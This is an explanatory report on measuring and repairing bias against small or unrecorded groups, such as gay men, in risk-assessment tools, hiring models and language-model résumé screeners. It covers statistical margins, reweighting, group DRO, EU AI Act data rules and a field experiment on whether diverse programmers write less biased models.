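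An item can predict well on average and still be wrong for gay men. The hypothetical figures below show how.

| | Men | Reoffend | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gay or bisexual men with male victims | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Other men with male victims | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Men with female victims only | 800 | 80 | 10% |

Of the 200 men with male victims, 40 (20%) reoffend, twice the rate for the other men. A validation study would therefore support the item. But the gay and bisexual men are no riskier than men with female victims, so the extra point overstates their risk. The real figures could also show the opposite. To find out, researchers would have to compare men by their own orientation, and no published validation of Static-99R seems to do so. Researchers were able to check the tool for Indigenous men because their data identified who was Indigenous.

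The closest evidence is indirect. Meyer and colleagues surveyed 964 people on US sex offender registers, 192 of them LGBTQ. About 6% had been convicted of another sexual offence since the one that put them on the register, and the rate did not differ between LGBTQ and straight respondents. But 6% of 192 is only about 12 people, so the true rate for the LGBTQ group could be from about 3% to 9%. The respondents also volunteered for an online survey and reported their own convictions. *Testing the Static-99R as a Global Screen* (Sandbukt, Skardhamar and colleagues, 2020) used official records to follow 858 men released from Norwegian prisons and tested all ten Static-99R items, but only 29 men reoffended, too few to divide by orientation with any precision.

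The extra point can matter a great deal in civil commitment, which allows 20 US states and the federal government to detain people after they finish a sentence for a sexual offence. Hoppe, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Civil Commitment of People Convicted of Sex Offenses in the United States*, found that in New York and Texas, men with male victims were two to three times as likely to face commitment as men with only female victims, among Black, white and Hispanic men alike. They infer that officials see gay and bisexual men as more dangerous. The difference could also come from the Static-99R item or from a real difference in risk, and the victims' sex alone isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

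Nobody knows how many of the detained men are gay. Type Investigations cites studies from eight states in which 30% to 47% of detained men had at least one male victim. In a newsletter survey with 80 responses, 11% identified as gay and 23% as bisexual, but the respondents were not a representative sample. Health privacy law keeps the men's records confidential, which protects them from exposure but also prevents outsiders from checking for discrimination.

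*Sex Crime and Sex*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, raises the legal question of whether judges and parole boards may use the male-victim item, or whether it discriminates by the sex of the victim. The post concerned RRASOR, an earlier tool in which a male victim counted for one of six points. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed COMPAS to use a defendant's sex because doing so made the tool more accurate. A similar defence of the male-victim item would be weaker if the item made predictions less accurate for gay men.

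An agency can test part of this without learning anyone's orientation. It can score past cases with and without the item and compare the accuracy. Helmus and Thornton note that single items usually have only a small association with reoffending, so removing the item may reduce accuracy only slightly. The comparison would show how much the item adds to accuracy overall, but not whether it is fair to gay men.

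### Signals of orientation in job applications

Employers rarely know applicants' sexual orientation, but a résumé may reveal it through a volunteer role or a mention of a partner. Tomasev and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding items associated with being queer to a résumé significantly lowered the scores people gave it. A model trained on such scores would learn the penalty, and adding more résumés scored by the same people would not remove it.

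Most of the evidence on language models is about other groups. The small gaps that Gao and colleagues found between names in recent models don't show how those models treat gay applicants, because a first name is a poor indicator of sexual orientation.

A researcher could run a paired audit with a different signal, listing one applicant as treasurer of an LGBT students' society and the other as treasurer of a chess club. Both résumés need the treasurer role because otherwise credit for the experience could cancel a penalty for the applicant's orientation. The model might also penalize any sign of activism, so a third version could list an environmental campaign. To test gender identity, the researcher could change pronouns. Keita and colleagues varied pronouns, names and titles together to compare men and women, and the same approach could include applicants who use "they".

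Software that screens applicants' social media posts poses another risk. Tomasev and colleagues describe a test in which a system for detecting toxic language routinely rated drag queens' posts as offensive as those of white supremacists. It also associated the words "gay", "queer" and "lesbian" with toxicity. Better data may help, since Alloula and colleagues found that training a toxicity model on more comments that mention sexual orientation made it more accurate on them. But that requires people to label the comments correctly, including jokes that sound rude to outsiders.

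### How quickly groups become too small

Suppose an employer did record orientation and found a 20% error rate among 50 gay applicants. The 95% margin of error for a rate p measured on n people is roughly

1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n]

which here is 1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8/50), or about 11 percentage points. The true error rate could be as low as 9% or as high as 31%. If the model's error rate for everyone else is 20%, the employer can't tell whether it treats gay applicants much better, much worse or the same. Halving the margin takes four times as many people, and a margin of 5 points takes about 246.

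The margin is wider for a false positive rate, because the rate is calculated only from people without the outcome. If 50 men had the same results as the men in the PATTERN study, about 27 would have no new arrest. A false positive rate of 29% among those 27 has a margin of about 17 points. The formula is also unreliable for very small groups. If a model makes no errors in a group of 10 people, the formula gives a margin of zero, but a model with a true error rate of 26% would have about a 1 in 20 chance of making none.

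Combining traits quickly produces groups of this size. The table starts with 10,000 hypothetical applicants, of whom half are women, 13% are Black, 40% are aged 40 or over and 5.6% are LGBTQ, with no link between these traits.

| Group | Applicants | Margin around a 20% error rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10,000 | 0.8 |
| Women | 5,000 | 1.1 |
| Black women | 650 | 3.1 |
| Black women aged 40 or over | 260 | 4.9 |
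| LGBTQ Black women aged 40 or over | 15 | 20 |

The employer would need about 34,000 applicants to expect even 50 people in the last group. A large vendor has more data. At the same shares, the 4.2 million applications that pymetrics scored would include about 6,000 from this group. But most of the applicants did not give their race, so an auditor could identify far fewer.

Combining attributes also increases the number of groups to test. Three categories of gender, five of race, three of age and four of orientation make 180 combinations. If an auditor tested all of them at the 5% level and the model treated every group equally, about 9 would appear to show a disparity by chance. New York's Local Law 144 does not require audits to cover age or orientation, which keeps the number of tests down.

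In the survey of registered sex offenders, for example, the 192 LGBTQ respondents included about 18 people of colour, 9 women and 7 transgender people. The unemployment rate for all LGBTQ respondents was 29%, with a margin of error of about 6 points. A 29% rate among the 18 people of colour would have a margin of 21 points. Meyer and colleagues therefore reported most results for the LGBTQ group as a whole, and warned that this could hide differences by sex and race.

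Merging small groups is risky because a model or policy can affect them differently, and a combined figure can hide the difference. Tomasev and colleagues cite a finding that US laws against employment discrimination raised gay men's hourly wages by 2.7% on average but lowered lesbians' employment by 1.7%. They also describe a medical model that identified 38.6% of future HIV cases overall, but 46.4% of those in men and none of those in women.

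### Checking for bias without exposing people

The simplest way to fill the gap is to ask people and let them refuse, but those who answer may differ from those who don't. Suppose 1,000 gay applicants apply and 300 disclose their orientation to an auditor. The model wrongly rejects 30% of these 300, many of whom mention LGBT groups on their résumés, and 20% of the other 700. The auditor would report an error rate of 30%, when the true rate for all 1,000 is 23%. The auditor would instead underestimate the error rate if the people the model treated worst were also the most afraid to answer.

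People may answer more freely if the employer never sees their answers. A university or regulator could collect the answers, match them to the model's decisions and send back only the error rate for each group. Even group figures can expose someone. If the report counts 20 gay employees in May and 19 in June, and only one person has left, the employer knows that person was gay. The outside body can withhold figures for groups below a minimum size, but a minimum of 50 would hide the last group in the table above. The outside body would also hold a list of names and orientations that someone could steal.

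Inferring sexual orientation from other data avoids asking people, but it gives poor estimates when the group is small. Suppose 5% of applicants are gay, and software correctly classifies 90% of gay people and 90% of everyone else. Among 1,000 applicants, it labels 45 gay people and 95 others as gay, so about two-thirds of the people it labels gay are not. If the hiring model's true error rate is 30% for gay applicants and 20% for the rest, an auditor using these labels would find error rates of about 23% for the people labelled gay and 20% for the others, a gap of 3 points instead of 10.

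Inferring sexual orientation more accurately would cause a different harm, because it would reveal the orientation of people who had chosen not to disclose it. In 2017, researchers at Stanford trained a model on 35,326 facial images and reported that it could guess sexual orientation with high accuracy. Critics have since found serious flaws in the study, but Tomasev and colleagues think accurate tools may yet be developed, perhaps based on people's behaviour online. They warn that governments that punish homosexuality could use such tools. An employer that builds one to audit its hiring could also misuse it or lose control of it.

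For hiring, paired audits are a safer place to start because the applicants are fictional and nobody has to disclose anything. These audits can show whether a model penalises a visible signal of orientation, but not how often real gay applicants show such signals or lose jobs because of them. They are less useful for a tool like Static-99R, because it has no field for orientation that a researcher could change. Prison systems would need a voluntary survey that researchers keep separate from prisoners' files and later link to data on reoffending.

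Some training methods are designed to protect groups that are not identified in the data. One of them, adversarially reweighted learning, uses a second model to search the recorded features for groups on which the first model performs badly, then gives those cases more weight in training. The second model can find gay applicants only to the extent that the recorded features set them apart. The method also relies on the labels being correct, so if the labels are recruiters' ratings, it would not remove a penalty contained in those ratings.

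## Repairing the data and the model

A developer who knows which cases belong to an underrepresented group can collect more of them, change how training uses the existing ones, or adjust the trained model's scores. How well these repairs work depends largely on how much new information about the group they add.

### Collecting more cases

In the best-known example, *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three companies' software for classifying faces as male or female. They used photographs of 1,270 members of African and European parliaments, chosen to balance sex and skin type better than earlier test sets did. The table shows error rates from spring 2017.

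| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

Buolamwini and Gebru define the error rate as one minus the predictive value. But for Microsoft and IBM, the average of the groups' error rates, weighted by group size, matches the overall rate, so each group's rate appears to be the share of its faces that the software got wrong.

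Some of the African photographs were of lower quality than the European ones, which could have explained the gap. But in the South African photographs, whose quality was comparable, the three systems still misclassified 24% to 36% of darker women and no lighter women. The companies had not disclosed their training data, so a scarcity of darker women in it was a plausible but unproven cause. Their scarcity in test data is better documented. According to *Gender Shades*, darker women made up only 4.4% of the people in one standard benchmark. On that benchmark, an error rate of 20.8% for darker women would add less than one percentage point to the overall error rate, which a company could easily overlook.

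*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reported new results from August 2018. All three companies in the first audit had released new versions within seven months of it, and their error rates for darker women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Microsoft had started at 20.8%, so its new rate was at most about 3%. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker women. The difference between the two groups suggests that public criticism prompted the improvement, although nobody had measured Amazon's or Kairos's earlier versions.

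The case shows that companies could fix the problem quickly, but it doesn't show that new data alone fixed it. Microsoft collected more diverse training data and also improved the classifier, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft retrains facial recognition AI to better recognize gender across skin tones*. The second audit used the same photographs as the first, so the companies may have tuned their software to them.

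Two of the three companies later withdrew from this market. IBM announced in 2020 that it would stop selling general-purpose face recognition and analysis software, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire the feature that classifies gender. HireVue said in 2021 that it had dropped facial analysis from its assessments. The error rates from 2017 and 2018 therefore can't be used to judge current products.

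Face analysis is also an unusually easy case, because photographs are plentiful and the right answer is usually known immediately. Suppose a state releases 60 Native American men from prison each year and wants 300 more cases for a risk tool that predicts rearrest within three years. It would need five years of releases, then three more years to observe the last outcomes. An employer can gather data faster by interviewing more applicants from a scarce group, as the exploring model in Li's study would. Rolf and colleagues warn that collecting data from particular groups can subject them to more surveillance or bypass their consent.

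### Weighting the cases already collected

If new cases are unavailable, the developer can make the existing ones count for more. In importance weighting, each case from group g gets the weight

w_g = γ_g / α_g

which is the group's share of the population divided by its share of the training data.

Suppose a group makes up 10% of the population but only 1% of 10,000 training cases, or 100 people. Reweighting gives each member of the group a weight of 0.10/0.01 = 10 and everyone else a weight of 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91. The 100 people now count as 1,000 and the other 9,900 count as 9,000, the same 10% to 90% split as in the population.

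However, the weighted data still contain only 100 people from the group, and one wrong label among them counts as much as 11 wrong labels among the rest. If individual errors vary equally in both groups, the variance of the estimated population error is 82% higher than it would be with 10,000 representative cases, so the weighted sample is only as informative as about 5,500 such cases. The small group accounts for 55% of the variance despite being 1% of the data.

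A developer who collected 1,000 cases from the group and 9,000 from everyone else would get the same expected result without weights and with less variance. More generally, Rolf and colleagues prove that whenever the weights depart from their ideal values, a different mix of cases gives the same expected value with lower variance. The ideal weight for a group is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of its errors, so groups whose errors vary equally should have equal weights.

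Weighting can still be very useful when the sample doesn't match the target population. In the recruitment example, the cut-off of 60 learned from 900 people in group A and 100 in group B misclassified 18% of applicants in a town where 90% belonged to group B. Weighting the sample to match the town gives each case from B a weight of 9 and each case from A a weight of about 0.11. The cut-off of 60 then produces 180 weighted errors and the cut-off of 50 only 20, so training selects 50 and the town's error rate falls to 2%. The remaining errors fall on group A, because weighting alone cannot give each group its own cut-off.

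In experiments on real data, Rolf and colleagues found that weighting did little to improve the models of online courses and census incomes and increased the error for book reviews. It helped more with the two image datasets, mainly when one group was very scarce.

### Training for the worst-off group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) changes the goal of training. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all cases, so a small group has little influence. Group DRO calculates the average error within each group and minimises the largest of these averages:

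choose f to minimise max_g [ (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(f(x_i), y_i) ]

Here f is the model, ℓ is the error on one case, and the sum runs over the n_g training cases from group g. The full method adds a penalty for model complexity.

In the recruitment example, ordinary training produces error rates of 0% for group A and 20% for group B. Moving the cut-off from 60 to 55 gives both groups an error rate of 10%, the lowest possible for the worse-off group. But it also raises the number of misclassified recruits from 20 to 100 out of 1,000. This counts as an improvement under group DRO, but an employer or a court might disagree.

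The drawback can be much smaller in practice. Rolf and colleagues found that, on the photographs and skin images, group DRO reduced the groups' errors more than a form of importance weighting that draws scarce cases more often in training. In some cases it also reduced the error for the whole population, for example when patients aged 55 and over made up less than 20% of the skin images. They didn't test group DRO on the other three datasets, because the algorithm does not easily fit the types of model they used on those. Those datasets resemble court files and job applications more closely than the images do, so the favourable results may not apply to sentencing and hiring.

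Both methods helped most when one group was very scarce, because the group then has little effect on ordinary training and changing the training goal makes a large difference. As the group's share approaches the best allocation, there is less to correct. Neither method did as well as training on a well-allocated sample, because they can only give more weight to data from the same few people. For many common types of model, the group DRO solution is equivalent to a particular set of group weights, so it has the same weakness.

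Group DRO can also focus on a group whose error it cannot reduce. If recruiters rated older applicants almost at random, the model's error for them would stay high whatever it learned, and training would keep making the model less accurate for other applicants in trying to lower it. Alloula and colleagues found that some of the groups on which their initial models did worst gained almost nothing from a larger share of the training data.

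### Refitting a score locally or by group

An agency that buys a risk tool from elsewhere can adjust it in three ways. Re-norming, which Wisconsin's draft recommended, changes people's deciles but not their raw scores. Recalibration keeps the ranking and matches the scores to local reoffending rates. Refitting estimates new weights for the items, which can also improve the ranking but needs far more data.

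Recalibration can work with a fairly small sample. Suppose a tool predicts that 20% of its lower-risk group and 40% of its higher-risk group will reoffend. A county follows 200 people from each group and finds rates of 10% and 20%, with margins of error of about 4 and 6 percentage points. That is enough to show that both predictions are too high and to replace them with better ones. If the county counts arrests, though, the new percentages are only local arrest rates, which may differ from reoffending rates.

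A developer can also fit a separate model for each group, but a small group may not have enough cases, as in Chen's preliminary tests. An option that needs less data from each group is to train one model on everyone and add a single term for each group. In a linear model with 15 features, a separate model trained on 100 people has an expected squared error roughly 16% above the unavoidable minimum. A shared model trained on 10,000 people, including those 100, has an expected squared error about 1.2% above the minimum if each feature has the same effect in both groups. If the effects differ, a single extra term cannot correct for that. Rolf and colleagues also found that errors for scarce groups could rise more steeply when they gave the model group membership as a feature.

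### Legal limits on using race or sex

The employer in the recruitment example could eliminate its errors by using a cut-off of 60 for group A and 50 for group B. US law generally prevents this if the groups are defined by race or sex. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The provision has no exception for adjustments that make the scores more accurate. How it applies to a model that reads résumés is less settled.

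Importance weighting and group DRO use group membership during training, but the finished model does not need an applicant's group as an input. This makes the two methods easier to defend than separate cut-offs, though not certain to be lawful. An employer also probably faces less legal risk if it repairs a model before use than if it changes the results once it knows who passed. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled that New Haven could not discard the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because of the candidates' race without strong evidence that using the results would have exposed the city to liability. The court added that, before giving a test, employers may consider how to design it to be fair to everyone.

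Government agencies that use risk scores must also comply with the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. If they classify people by race, they must show that the classification is narrowly tailored to a compelling purpose. The test for sex is less strict, requiring a substantial link to an important purpose. This difference may help explain why PATTERN has separate scales for men and women but not for Black and white prisoners. Wisconsin's Supreme Court did not decide the equal protection question in *Loomis*.

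### Synthetic records

Developers can also generate synthetic cases. A common method called SMOTE takes two similar real cases from the scarce category and creates a new one with values between theirs. For example, two applicants with four and six years of experience might produce a synthetic applicant with five. Generative models instead learn the overall pattern of the data and use it to generate new records.

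Both methods depend on the real cases. If a firm has 100 older applicants and recruiters underrated all of them, 900 synthetic applicants based on them will probably have low ratings too. Synthetic records can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. With an error rate of 20%, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points for the 100 real applicants but would appear to be about 2.5 points for all 1,000 records, even though the firm still has data on only 100 people.

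Bhattacharya and colleagues warn that uncontrolled generation can preserve the original bias or create impossible people, such as an obese patient with a body mass index below 18. An equivalent in hiring would be a 22-year-old with 15 years of experience. The researchers propose that experts in the field set limits on the generated values, remove implausible records and check how the model responds to the rest. Five healthcare experts helped design a prototype and liked the idea, but the study did not measure whether the resulting data made any model more accurate.

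Language models can write synthetic résumés, but they may add their own bias. In résumés written by GPT-4o mini, for example, women were younger and less experienced than men. A firm that used such résumés to add women to its data would train its screening model on that difference.

### Corrections inside a language model

An employer that uses a chat model to screen applicants usually cannot change its training data. It can write better instructions, but these proved unreliable in tests by Karvonen and Marks (2025) and Kondapally and colleagues (2026).

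Karvonen and Marks also changed the models' internal calculations. They compared the numbers inside each model for texts that differed in race or gender and found the direction in which those numbers shifted. As the model read each résumé, they set the numbers' position along that direction to a neutral value, so the model could no longer use the difference. The gaps in interview rates fell below 2.5 percentage points in every test and usually below 1 point, and the models otherwise worked about as well as before.

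This method worked better than instructions and does not require retraining. But it requires access to the model's internals, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not give ordinary customers. It also works only for traits the developer thought to look for, so a correction for race and gender would not necessarily remove a bias against older applicants.

### When balancing does nothing or does harm

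Studies disagree about how much a balanced sample helps. Alloula and colleagues cite several in which resampling the data to balance the groups made models much fairer. They also cite two studies of medical images in which accuracy for women stayed the same or sometimes fell as women's share of the training data rose. Other studies they cite found that equal proportions did not produce the fairest model, and one attributed this to the task being harder for some groups than others.

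Balancing is unlikely to help when the model already represents the groups almost identically, as under the latent separation hypothesis, or when most of a group's error is noise. It can do harm when the added cases come from a different setting or have worse labels, or when the developer discards good cases from the larger group. If a firm has records for 9,000 men and 1,000 women and deletes 8,000 of the men's records, the groups become equal in size, but the firm loses most of its data on features that matter for both.

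Before paying for more data, a developer can run a cheap test. The developer trains one model with the scarce group's existing cases and another with those cases replaced by the same number from other groups, then compares the two on members of the scarce group left out of both training sets. If the models perform equally well, more cases from the scarce group are unlikely to help much, unless the existing ones were too few to make a difference. As in other such tests, the recorded outcomes may be wrong, so equally good results could mean only that both models predict biased ratings equally well.

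### What the EU AI Act requires of data

European Union law requires training, validation and test data for high-risk AI systems to be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors", according to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 10*. The data must also have statistical properties suited to the groups on whom the system will be used, and take account of the place and setting of use. A risk tool developed in one country would therefore need data suited to the courts or prisons of any other country where it is used.

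In addition to representative data, Article 10 requires developers to look for gaps and biases and to state what they assume the data measure, which matters when they use arrests as a label. They must pay particular attention to systems whose outputs affect later inputs, as when predictions steer police patrols. However, the article sets no minimum number of cases per group and does not define "sufficiently representative", so a developer could comply in good faith and still have very few cases from a small group.

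The high-risk uses in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* include software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. They also include tools that law enforcement authorities use to assess the risk of reoffending, if the assessment is not based solely on profiling, and systems that help judges interpret facts and apply the law. A risk score used at sentencing could fall under either of the last two categories, depending on who uses it and how.

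These rules do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III.

The same regulation changed the rules on sensitive data, which developers may need in order to find out whether a model treats groups differently. It deleted the old exception in Article 10(5) and replaced it with a broader Article 4a. Under the definition quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, sensitive data include racial or ethnic origin, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. Developers of high-risk systems may use such data to detect and correct bias only if

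- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot do the job
- they limit reuse, control access and protect people's identities
- no other party receives or gains access to the data
- they delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends
- they record why they needed the data.

Article 4a extends this permission to employers and agencies that use high-risk systems, and to developers and users of other AI systems, but does not oblige them to look for bias. The European Commission had proposed a looser test of necessity, but legislators restored the requirement that the use be strictly necessary, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

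Synthetic data could rarely replace real data for measuring how a model treats gay applicants, because nobody can generate realistic records of a group without knowing something about its real members. The ban on sharing data may be a bigger obstacle, because it could complicate an audit in which an outside body collects people's answers and matches them to an employer's decisions.

Many existing systems may be exempt from Article 10 for years. The European Union applies the high-risk rules to systems already on the market before December 2027 only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities, which would include many prison and court tools, must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A company could therefore keep selling an unchanged résumé screener without meeting the new data requirements. If regulators count retraining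 on better data as a significant design change, the company would also have a reason not to retrain it.

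## Whether diverse development teams build fairer models

Developers rarely reweight a sample or collect more cases from a group unless someone has noticed a problem. Advocates of diversity argue that mixed teams notice more, so AI would be fairer if more women and members of minorities built it. The simplest version of this claim is that a woman would write less biased code than a man doing the same job. The strongest version is about the decisions a team makes before anyone writes code, such as what the model should predict, which data to use and how to test it. A team of people with different backgrounds may see risks in these decisions that a uniform team would miss, and this could be true even if women and men write equally biased code.

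### How a team's make-up could affect a model

Developers' backgrounds could influence their choice of label. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga (2021), in *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems*, give the example of a healthcare algorithm that used the cost of patients' care to measure how much care they needed. Because access to care and spending differed by race, it systematically underestimated Black patients' needs. Someone whose relatives had gone without treatment might have objected to that label, just as someone from a heavily policed neighbourhood might object to counting drug arrests as reoffending. However, state governments often decide what a risk tool should predict before paying an outside company to build it, so diversity in the company's team may come too late to affect the label.

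Team members may also notice that people like them are missing from the data. *No computation without representation* (Kuhlman, Jackson and Chunara, 2020) suggests that the designers of face analysis software may not have thought about skin colours other than their own or those of most people around them.

A diverse team might test the model on more groups, including those that New York's hiring audits leave out, such as older or gay applicants. But no team can include someone from every group. If 13% of engineers were Black and 5.6% were LGBTQ, a random team of five would include a Black member about half the time (1 − 0.87⁵) and an LGBTQ member about a quarter of the time. A written list of groups to test would work for any team.

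Choosing labels, spotting gaps in the data and planning tests all depend on what team members know. According to Fazelpour and De-Arteaga, differences in knowledge help most with complex, open-ended tasks and little with tasks that are easy or follow prescribed steps. They also warn against assuming that everyone in a group thinks alike. For example, a Black engineer from a wealthy suburb may know no more about police patrols than her white colleagues do.

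Finally, team members have to speak up. Members of a uniform group tend to leave things unsaid because they assume their colleagues already know them, and they feel pressure to agree. In a visibly mixed group, people expect differences and share more. A mixed team could therefore make better decisions even if its members all had the same knowledge.

Which team counts as the most diverse depends on how diversity is defined. Suppose 40% of the population belongs to a dominant group and 20% to each of three others. If diversity means equal shares, the most diverse team has 25% from each group. If it means matching the population, the most diverse team is split 40/20/20/20. If it means including people whom the dominant group has shut out, the most diverse team might come mainly from one of the smaller groups. A study that uses one of these definitions may not show whether teams that are diverse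 by another definition build fairer models.

### Who builds AI

Kuhlman and colleagues argue that the people who study and build AI are unrepresentative in the same ways as the data. They found that 44 of 57 fairness experiments in papers from two 2019 AI ethics conferences concerned race or gender. Yet in a 2018 survey of 169 PhD-granting programmes in the US and Canada, 77.7% of computer science students were male, 2.0% were Black and 1.7% were Latino.

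The racial figures are easy to misread because 62.6% of the students came from abroad. The survey seems to have recorded race only for the other 37.4%. If so, about 5% of those students were Black and 4.5% Latino, still well below those groups' shares of the US population. The figures also describe students in 2018, so they are only a rough guide to who builds AI now.

Kuhlman and colleagues cite machine learning practitioners who blamed some of their blind spots on a lack of diversity in their own teams. They also list biased systems that a more diverse team might have avoided. But these examples include no comparison with diverse teams. If 90% of teams were uniform and both kinds of team failed equally often, uniform teams would still account for 90% of the failures. The three companies in *Gender Shades* reduced their error rates for darker women within seven months, probably without much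 change in who worked for them, so an outside audit may have done what a more diverse team was supposed to do.

There are other reasons to want a more diverse workforce, such as equal access to good jobs. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga object to making people from marginalised groups justify their presence by improving a team's performance.

### The Columbia field experiment

*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020), a study from Columbia University, is the most direct test of the individual claim. About 400 machine learning engineers each built a model that predicted people's mathematics scores from the kind of biographical details found on a job application. Each engineer then applied the model to 20,000 new people, producing 8.2 million predictions in all.

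The scores came from an international test of adult skills run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Using them avoided the subjective ratings and missing outcomes that complicate hiring data.

The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups. According to *Biased Programmers?*, the plan Cowgill and Dell'Acqua registered in 2019, the skewed data favoured people who fitted stereotypes about who is good at mathematics. If such a sample leaves out many high-scoring women, a model trained on it will underestimate women's scores.

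| Training data | Extra help | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Skewed against women | None | The baseline for comparison |
| Representative | None | Less bias, and engineers worked longer |
| Skewed against women | A reminder that algorithms can be biased | More accurate predictions, but mainly because of lower variance, not lower bias |
| Skewed against women | The reminder and a plain-language paper on correcting skewed samples | Less bias among engineers who understood the advice, but most did not follow it, and the group did worse than with the reminder alone |

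The researchers tested every model on a representative sample of people, even if its training data were skewed, so all the engineers had a reason to make their models accurate for everyone. Most of the engineers were taking a machine learning course, where the task was graded homework. The researchers randomly assigned the students one of two pass marks and one of two amounts of extra credit to see whether stronger incentives reduced bias. They also hired 60 freelancers, who competed for prizes and bonuses.

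To measure bias, the researchers compared predictions with real scores. They also ran a paired audit of each model, changing only the person's gender.

Skewed data caused most of the bias. About a third of the benefit of better data came indirectly, because engineers who received it put in more effort and responded more to the incentives. The engineers' characteristics seemed to matter much less. The researchers found no evidence that code was less biased when written by women, members of minorities, or engineers who showed less bias on the Implicit Association Test, which here measured how strongly people associate careers with one gender.

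The researchers' published summary does not give the size of these differences or their margins of error, so it is hard to tell how large an advantage the experiment could have missed. The margins of error can be roughly estimated from the sample. About 300 engineers received skewed data, and if they resembled the whole sample, 87 were women and only about 15 were Black or Latino. The margin of error would then be about a quarter of a standard deviation for comparing women with men, and about half a standard deviation for comparing Black or Latino engineers with everyone else. The experiment could therefore have detected a large difference between women and men, but it provides little evidence about Black and Latino engineers. The summary also doesn't define "minority", and more than half of the engineers were East Asian.

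### Why averaging a man's and a woman's model can help

Models built by women were no less biased than those built by men, but they made different mistakes. Two models built by men were more likely to be wrong about the same people in the same way, so averaging a man's model with a woman's gave better predictions than averaging two men's.

Let e₁ and e₂ be two models' errors for the same person. Each has variance s², and the correlation between them is r. The error of the average prediction is (e₁ + e₂)/2, so its variance is

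(s² + s² + 2rs²)/4 = s²(1 + r)/2

If r is 1, the models make the same errors and averaging does not reduce the variance. If r is 0.8 for two men's models and 0.4 for a man's and a woman's, averaging reduces the variance to 0.9s² for the first pair and 0.7s² for the second. These correlations are hypothetical, since the summary does not report the real ones. It describes the errors of men's and women's models as uncorrelated. If that were literally true, r would be 0 and averaging would halve the variance.

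Adding more people who make similar mistakes does not help much. If each model's error has variance s² and any two errors have correlation r, the error of the average of n models has variance s²[r + (1 − r)/n], which never falls below rs². If r is 0.8 among men's models, averaging ten of them gives 0.82s². That is still worse than the 0.7s² from averaging one man's model and one woman's if their errors have a correlation of 0.4.

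Averaging models' predictions does not reduce a bias that the models share. Suppose every model underestimates women's scores by 5 points on average, and its errors have a standard deviation of 10 points around that average. Each model's mean squared error is the bias squared plus the variance.

| Prediction for women | Average underestimate | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One engineer's model | 5 | 100 | 125 |
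| Average of two men's models | 5 | 90 | 115 |
| Average of a man's and a woman's | 5 | 70 | 95 |

The mixed pair makes the most accurate predictions, but it still underestimates women by 5 points. An employer who used these predictions to rank applicants would place women too low. If both engineers train on the same small sample, averaging their predictions also does not remove the errors caused by that sample.

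Most teams build one model together instead of averaging separate ones, so the gain from averaging may not carry over to ordinary work. A developer can also get models with different errors by combining different algorithms, without changing the team.

Some press accounts overstated this result. VentureBeat, a technology news site, misinterpreted the findings and had to correct its headline and article. The corrected article still concludes that more diverse teams reduce the chance of "compounding biases", but the experiment showed only that averaging reduces errors the models don't share. Klein (2020) writes in *Seeking More Objective AI Algorithms*, a report on an MIT seminar, that biased programmers as well as biased data affected the outcomes, because data, effort and incentives reinforce one another. But that interaction means only that engineers worked harder when they had better data,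 which is not evidence that they were prejudiced.

### What the experiment could not test

Fazelpour and De-Arteaga object that the Columbia experiment left out most of the ways diversity could help. The engineers worked alone, so nobody could speak up in a discussion. The researchers had already chosen the label, the features and the measure of success. The only remaining way to help was to notice that women were missing from the data, which was difficult because the researchers had disguised the names of the features, including gender.

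An engineer could have compared the training data with the 20,000 new people, whose features she also had, and seen that the two groups differed. The engineers who followed the technical advice did reduce bias, so correcting the data was possible. The task was also easier than real work in one way, because correcting the sample raised an engineer's score. A company's test data often have the same gaps as its training data, so an engineer who makes the same correction there may see no improvement, or even a drop in measured accuracy.

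The objection therefore limits what the experiment shows but does not make it irrelevant. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga accept that many engineers work on tasks that others defined. For those jobs, the experiment is a reason to doubt that hiring more women will make the code less biased. It does not show what would happen if the same women helped choose the label.

Another experiment casts doubt on the idea that women are naturally better at noticing who is missing. In *Identifying and Overcoming Gender Barriers in Tech*, Feld, Ip and colleagues (2022) asked human resources and technology professionals to judge programmers from their résumés. Male and female programmers had performed about equally well on a skills test, but the professionals expected the women to do worse. Female assessors underrated women the most. They were also more prone to selection neglect, which means treating a selected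 group as typical. Women who apply for programming jobs may be much better programmers than women in general, and an assessor who overlooks this will underrate them.

This applies to the people who label training data as well as to development teams. If a firm trains a model on recruiters' ratings, replacing male recruiters with female ones won't necessarily make the ratings fairer to women.

### Teams that decide what to build

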